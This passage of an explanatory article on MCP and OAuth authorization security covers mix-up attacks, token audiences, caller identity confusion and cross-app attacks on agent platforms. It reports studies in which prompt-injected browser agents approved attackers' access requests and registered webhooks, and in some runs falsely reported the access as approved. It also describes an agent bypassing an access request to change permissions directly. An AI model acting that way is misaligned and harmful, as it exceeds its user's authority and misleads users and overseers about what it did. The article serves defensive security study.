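The same revision made it harder to carry out mix-up attacks, such as the one in which a malicious server gets Quill to hand over RepoBridge's code. This matters more now that anyone can look up the client ID that the attacker needs. Clients must now check the "iss" value, which identifies the authorization server that sent a response. If the value names RepoBridge when Quill expected the attacker's server, Quill has to stop. MCP only recommends that servers send "iss", and clients can't check the value if it's missing. Parecki and Smith require servers that accept metadata files to send it.

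The standard is unfinished. The IETF's working group was on its third numbered revision on 2 November 2026, while MCP's July rules still refer to the first version, number 00. Servers are probably further behind. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that any server from the protocol's first year likely carries assumptions that the rules have since dropped.

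Obsidian Security made the only count of servers that support metadata files. It tested 78 MCP authorization servers for its January 2026 report and found 3 that did. That was within weeks of the November revision, so the low figure is unsurprising and is weak evidence of support in late 2026.

Parecki says the code editor VS Code was the first MCP client to support the metadata files, and that it did so before they were officially in the protocol. Zuplo, which sells gateways for such connections, reports on its compatibility page *Claude Code* that by 31 July 2026 Claude Code also published one and used its address as its client ID. On the server side, FastMCP's proxy accepts metadata files unless the operator turns them off, so upgrading can add support without anyone choosing it. The OpenID Foundation included the files in compatibility tests it organised in August 2026.

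Login providers have changed less. Zuplo's *Dynamic Client Registration not supported in MCP clients* reports that even Okta, Auth0 and Keycloak, which do have registration endpoints, ship them switched off or restricted. It recommends that developers who don't want to register each application by hand put another authorization server, that is, a proxy, in front of the login provider. Zuplo has an interest in that advice, but the same advice led to RepoBridge. For now, metadata files seem more likely to change how programs identify themselves to proxies than to make proxies unnecessary.

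### When the organisation decides

Metadata files still leave the decision to Ana. An optional MCP extension for companies, enterprise-managed authorization, instead lets an organisation's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work applications, decide which MCP servers they can use. Okta developed the approach as Cross App Access and announced its adoption into MCP in *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* when the November 2025 revision came out. The extension became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026).

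Suppose Ana's employer uses it for Quill and RepoBridge:

1. An administrator allows Ana's department to use RepoBridge.
2. Ana logs in to Quill with her work account.
3. Quill asks the identity provider for access to RepoBridge on her behalf. The provider checks the policy, which can depend on her role and the groups she belongs to.
4. If the policy allows it, the provider gives Quill a signed statement made out to RepoBridge's authorization server.
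5. Quill exchanges the statement there for an access token.

Atlassian stresses that the server receiving the statement still controls its own access tokens. But Ana's browser never opens RepoBridge's login page or a consent page, so the attacker's link doesn't work as long as RepoBridge has closed its ordinary login for these users. Otherwise, the old attack is still possible through that login.

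The organisation's policy replaces the consent registry. InfoQ (2026) cites an article by Ehsan Hosseini in which the identity provider determines which clients can reach which servers, much as RepoBridge's table did for each user. An administrator has more time to check a client than Ana does in the middle of other work, and the research on consent pages suggests that her approval gave little protection. When she leaves the company, one change can end her access everywhere. The announcement on Model Context Protocol's blog adds that employees can no longer connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, because they never pick an account.

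In return, Ana can't refuse a program that her employer has approved, and she may not know that it can read her repositories. A mistake that used to affect one person now affects everyone in the group. The policy also decides only whether a connection is allowed, so Quill could still delete a project that it should only have read. InfoQ, citing Hosseini, reports that the policy doesn't replace separate controls on sensitive actions.

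The extension alone also doesn't address rb-1. RepoBridge needs a Codebarn token for Ana, and unless Codebarn also accepts statements from her employer's identity provider, she has to log in to Codebarn through RepoBridge in the ordinary way. That login still needs a state value tied to her browser.

The identity provider, the client and the server must all support the extension. At the June announcement, Okta was the only identity provider that did. Anthropic's Claude applications and VS Code supported it as clients, and the servers included those of Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma and Linear. People who use MCP outside work have no administrator to decide for them. The Model Context Protocol's description of the extension calls individual consent ideal for consumer applications, so the proxy's consent page remains the main safeguard for someone like Ana, who uses her own account.

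## 2026: agents that approve access and servers that confuse their callers

A consent registry records that someone clicked "allow" in a user's browser. RepoBridge treats that record as evidence that Ana read the page and approved the client. After the login, RepoBridge still has to match every tool call to the right user and refuse tokens meant for other servers. Researchers have reported failures at each of these points, in systems whose consent records could have been accurate.

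### Browser agents that click "approve"

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for its user. At each step, a model receives the text of the current page and chooses an action, such as following a link or pressing a button. If the browser is logged in to the user's accounts, websites treat the agent's actions as the user's own.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on one page could get such an agent to approve a stranger's access request on another site. Hossen ran all the sites on a local test server with invented accounts. The agents were built on browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

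In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. Hossen had added a two-sentence note to the page that described an access review as holding up the work and linked to the review. The link led to another site's consent page, where a program called Billing Export Helper was requesting access to the user's workspace. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete the pending setup tasks in a guide. A note in the guide supplied a webhook, an outside web address that would receive the account's billing events.

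Without a defence, the agents took the action the note was meant to trigger in all 73 runs, with 53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations. With a harmless note, they did so in none of 92 runs. The agents didn't hide what they had done. One using GPT-5.5 reported that it had verified and then approved the request, although the user had asked only for a summary.

The consent page displayed a permission with "privileged" in its name. Asking the reader to review the details before approving made no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested on that version of the page. This is discouraging for MCP's rules on what a consent page must show, which rely on the reader to stop if something looks wrong.

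The 100% rate comes from two models, one framework and one fairly direct note per scenario, with 5 to 10 runs for most combinations. On an earlier version of the pages, the older gpt-5.4 approved in 4 of 10 runs. With a vaguer note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 also approved in 4 of 10 runs and gpt-5.4 in none. The main runs were in June 2026, and newer models may do better.

Hossen then added an instruction to the agent's prompt saying that page text was untrusted and only the user's task could authorize access. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. On the earlier pages, which marked the note as untrusted and used the words "OAuth consent", the same instruction had cut approvals to 1 in 10. A developer who tested only on those pages would have overestimated the instruction's effect.

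The other defence was a check at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorizes, which Hossen calls the authority envelope, and it refuses anything not on the list. For an access grant, the list names a particular client and account, and for a webhook, a particular address. A request for a summary authorizes nothing, so its list is empty.

The agents were as easy to mislead as before. They sent the unauthorized request in all 70 runs with this check, often more than once, and the service refused it every time. The service also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

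In another test, the user named one workspace and the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong one in all 5 runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all 8. The check stopped the wrong approvals only because its list included the account, since a list of client names alone would have let them through.

RepoBridge could use the same check, with some changes. Its list would have to identify Quill by client ID or redirect URI, because the attacker's c-77 can also call itself Quill. RepoBridge would also need to know that an agent was controlling Ana's browser, and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't influence. Hossen's test server had both from the start. The software that drew up the lists recognised only two fixed ways of wording a task, so the study doesn't show how well a program could draw up lists for ordinary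 requests. The check is probably most practical for a company that runs both the agent and the service.

### What would prove that a person approved

Suppose Ana's browser agent reads a page with a note like Hossen's, and the link leads to a RepoBridge login for c-77. RepoBridge has no entry for Ana and c-77, so it shows its consent page, and the agent presses "allow".

RepoBridge's other protections don't help. The secret in the form is correct because the agent loaded the real page. The ban on framing has no effect because the agent opened the page normally. The state cookie matches because a single browser did everything. RepoBridge then saves an entry for c-77, just as it would if Ana had pressed the button. An investigator would find a record that Ana approved the client, with nothing to show that she hadn't been looking.

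Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, writes in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, "If the agent can click its own approve button, the record means nothing." He suggests that an ordinary session may be enough for routine requests, but that riskier ones should require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that detects a live person. The approval record should also state what the person saw, cover only that, and expire.

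Vuppala's example is an employee who wants to view one dashboard. The system accepts her confirmation once, for a single request for viewing access to that dashboard. A different dashboard or access level needs a new confirmation, so this is much stricter than a consent registry.

The article is advice rather than a study, but it describes a test in which the tester told an agent that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the access request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permissions directly. The test involved no attacker or planted text, so a filter for malicious instructions would have found nothing.

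A passkey tap would stop the agent from approving c-77 alone, though RepoBridge would first have to give Ana an account to attach the passkey to. The tap also wouldn't show that she understood the request. In 49 of the 53 runs where Hossen's check had blocked an access grant, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step for the user. Ana would get the attacker's request from her own assistant and might well approve it. In two other runs, the agent wrongly reported that the access had been approved. Hossen therefore recommends that the service tell the user its decision directly instead of relying on the agent's summary. It seems sensible for the service to ask for approval directly too, for example with a prompt on Ana's phone that names the client and the destination.

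### Servers that reuse one caller's login for another

Now suppose Ana approved Quill herself and the registry is correct, but RepoBridge keeps her Codebarn token in one shared place and uses it for every tool call. Another program could then call RepoBridge and read her repositories without logging in or going through the consent page.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. They collected the source code of 6,137 MCP servers, written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and built a tool called MCPAuthChecker to examine it. The tool works in three steps:

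1. It finds the points where a tool call from outside starts to run the server's code.
2. It follows the code from there to sensitive operations, such as running commands or reading files, and looks for a check on whoever made this particular call.
3. If there is a check but its effect is unclear, it runs the server on a test machine, sends a call, and observes whether the call succeeds.

The paper reports that 2,846 servers (46.4%) were insecure. Judging by its percentages, its detailed results appear to cover only 5,400 of the servers, and 52.7% of those were insecure.

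| What the server does | Servers | Share of 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks the caller | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| Checks once, then reuses the stored result | 242 | 4.5% |
| Checks while running, but relies on shared memory or covers only some calls | 1,639 | 30.4% |

Some servers appear in more than one row. Popular servers were not reliably safe, since 43 of the 66 with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were insecure. The tool makes mistakes, but too few to change the overall finding. Its recall in detecting authorization was 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for the other two languages, with false positives below 5%.

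The tests by Huang and colleagues don't show how many of these servers an attacker could reach in normal use. The researchers assume that the attacker can send tool calls to a server that a legitimate user has already authorized. But many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and exchange messages with a single program over standard input and output. These servers may have no caller check because they expect only one caller, and the Model Context Protocol advises them to take credentials from their environment instead of using its OAuth rules. To test every server in the same way, the researchers put a program in front of them that passes on remote calls.

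The 46.4% is therefore best read as the share of servers that would be unsafe if other programs could reach them. The survey by Zhou and colleagues is the better guide to servers that strangers can reach, because it counted only live servers on the internet.

Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Two of these already had CVE numbers, and the developers of a third had fixed the problem. They also describe servers for Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data that log in once, at startup, with a powerful credential. Anyone who can call such a server can use that credential without seeing it, and its requests look normal to the outside service.

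The paper's remedy is to create a separate session for each connection, tied to the caller's identity and token. In its sample code, the server compares a name the caller supplies with the client ID stored next to the token. This check needs strengthening because a hostile program could supply the right ID.

The remedy also depends on sessions, which the protocol no longer has. Under the Model Context Protocol's current security guidance, a server that implements authorization must verify every request. If it stores data between requests, it should store that data under the user ID from the verified token. RepoBridge would then look up Ana's Codebarn token only for calls carrying a valid RepoBridge token in her name.

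### Tokens issued for one server and used at another

A valid token isn't necessarily meant for the server that receives it. Suppose Ana's employer runs a calendar server and a payroll server, and one authorization server issues tokens for both. Quill sends its calendar token to the calendar server with every call, so an attacker who breaks into that server can copy the token. If the payroll server checks only that the token is genuine and belongs to Ana, the attacker can use it there too.

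The remedy is to mark each token with its audience, the server it is for. The Model Context Protocol requires the client to name that server in a "resource" parameter when it requests a token, and requires the server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Some authorization servers don't support the parameter, but clients must send it anyway, and the MCP server must still find a way to confirm that a token was issued for it.

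According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026), FastMCP's OAuth proxy ignored the resource parameter and marked every token with an audience based on its own base URL, which the operator had set at startup. If the calendar and payroll servers had shared such a proxy, their tokens would have carried the same audience, and the payroll server could have accepted a calendar token even after checking the audience correctly.

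*CVE-2025-69196*, MITRE's official record of the flaw, lists all versions before 2.14.2 as affected. GitLab rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10, assuming an attack would be difficult and require some user action but could expose and alter important data.

A related mistake is token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token from the client without checking that it was issued for that server, and forwards it to the service behind it. If RepoBridge did this, Quill would send a Codebarn token and RepoBridge would pass it on. The security guidance gives several reasons for forbidding this:

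- RepoBridge might be unable to tell its clients apart, because it may not be able to read a token that Codebarn issued.
- Codebarn's logs could attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- Someone with a stolen Codebarn token could use RepoBridge to extract data.
- Codebarn might assume that RepoBridge had already checked the token.

Passthrough also makes the consent registry irrelevant. RepoBridge checks the registry when a client logs in, but a program that already has a Codebarn token never needs to log in at RepoBridge.

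Even without passthrough, a registry can't replace an audience check. In the payroll example, Ana approved Quill, and the stolen token is the one Quill received, so a payroll server that looked her up in a shared registry at every call would find a correct entry. Adding the approved server to each entry, as Parecki and Smith's rule on remembered approvals implies, would help only if the payroll server could also tell which server the token was for. An audience check can't replace the registry either, because the token that c-77 obtained in the original attack really was issued for RepoBridge.

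### Platforms that connect many tools

Many companies now build agents on platforms that handle OAuth for them. The platform logs users in to services such as Dropbox or GitHub, stores the tokens, and gives the agent a reference to each token, called a connection. A connection belongs to one tool, one agent and one user. In *Back to the Future*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Luo, Wang and colleagues reported 16 cases in which a platform could mix up at least one of the three.

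| What went wrong | Cases | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| One user started the login and another finished it | 5 | confirm that both are the same user |
| The platform sent the browser to an address the attacker chose | 2 | match the address exactly |
| Several agents shared a client ID, so one inherited another's consent | 3 | give each agent its own client ID |
| The platform sent a code to the wrong agent's tool | 6 | give each tool of each agent its own redirect URI |

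The first row is the attack that got past Square's consent page. The third row is the original attack on Ana, on a different kind of platform, and a consent check for each agent would stop it. The platform can also remove the cause by having each agent's developer register with the outside service. It can do this because the developers have accounts on the platform, whereas RepoBridge has to accept unknown clients.

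The code can go to the wrong tool even when every consent is genuine. Suppose Ana has connected Codebarn to an automation platform, and the attacker has published a tool of their own there:

1. Ana follows a link to connect the attacker's tool, and the platform notes that this login belongs to that tool.
2. The tool's login page forwards her browser to Codebarn, with the platform's own client ID and the state value from step 1.
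3. Codebarn recognises the platform, skips its consent page and sends a code to the platform's callback address.
4. The platform looks up the state value, concludes that the code came from the attacker's tool, and sends the code to the attacker's server to redeem it.

Ana had approved the platform at Codebarn, so checking a list of approved clients would not reveal a problem. The attack resembles the mix-up attack through a malicious MCP server, except that the platform makes the mistake instead of Quill.

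The same team had presented this attack at Black Hat in 2024, in *One Hack to Rule Them All*, which explained that a platform has to keep track of both the app and the user during a login. The team found 24 platforms vulnerable to this and related attacks. The work became a 2025 conference paper, *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues. According to its abstract, 11 of the 18 popular platforms studied were open to takeover in this way, and another 5 to a related forgery. They included platforms from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and one of the flaws was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

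On the older platforms, the attacker had to get a malicious tool into a marketplace. Agent platforms make this step easier because any customer can define tools for their own agent. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Luo and colleagues created an agent whose login pages were on their own domain. One click by the victim gave them a code for another agent that only the victim's organisation could use, and they logged in to that agent as the victim. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it. *Connector OAuth Security*, a page from the team's lab at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, shows a similar attack between customers of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which Amazon has also fixed.

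The fixes can cause new problems. Two Microsoft products sent the browser back to the agent's website after a login, as Amazon's service now does, but didn't check the return address strictly enough, which gave attackers a new way to collect codes. If the agent is in a chat application such as Slack or Telegram, the browser can't easily return to the conversation, so Copilot Studio has the user copy a PIN into the chat. This is better than no check, but ConsentFix showed that people will copy a login secret to the wrong place if a page asks them to.

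### Is a misled agent a confused deputy?

RepoBridge could have avoided giving Ana's access to c-77, because c-41 and c-77 were separate entries in its own records and a few lines of code could have told them apart every time. Hossen's agents had no similarly reliable way to separate the user's instructions from the page's. The model received the user's task and the page as one body of text, and misjudged whose instructions it should follow.

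David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Prompt injection plants instructions in text that a model will read. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such boundary. David C therefore argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a model.

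*Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes agents, which are unclear about what their user intended, from traditional confused deputies, which are unclear about which party they are serving. This matches Hossen's results, in which the agents reported the approvals as progress on the user's task.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that uses its own permission to reach a resource on behalf of a logged-in user who isn't allowed to reach it. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. Hardy's customer fits this definition, but Hossen's user doesn't, because account holders may approve access to their own accounts. Taken literally, the definition would also exclude the attack on Ana, who is allowed to read her own repositories.

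Gallo's refined definition works better here because it depends on whether the party whose request chose the target was entitled to cause the action. In Hossen's test, that party is the person who wrote the note, who chose which request the agent would approve but had no right to cause the approval. The definition also covers the case in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), where an attacker takes control of an agent with few permissions and uses it to send a forged message to one with more.

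Because the two problems share a name, a developer might conclude that a consent registry protects against both. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, avoids this confusion by grouping threats by remedy. It puts confused deputies under access control, where the remedy is a policy that software enforces, and gives prompt injection its own category, where the remedy is to isolate outside content from the model's instructions.

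Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, attributes the mistake to the software around the model. The paper examines three widely used agent toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three can limit which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the specific values it supplies. An agent that is allowed to change a payout account can therefore enter an attacker's account number.

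Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a fixed, malicious tool call. LangChain carried it out, but ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checking program, refused it because the account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could learn from each refusal. These tests are small and come from the program's author, but their results agree with those of Hossen's tests, in which the agents were misled every time and the service still granted nothing.

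David C also recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model, and repeats a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Ana's agent could then no longer approve access once it had read a stranger's page. The rule resembles the "hat switching" that Tymshare added for its compiler, except that the software around the model has to make the switch. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop an agent from reading a customer's email and then issuing a refund the customer is owed.

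Checking values against a list avoids that problem, but someone has to know the permitted values in advance. An operator can list the company's payout accounts. But if Ana asks an agent to find a suitable supplier and pay the deposit, she is deliberately leaving the choice to the agent, which will probably make it by reading the suppliers' own websites.
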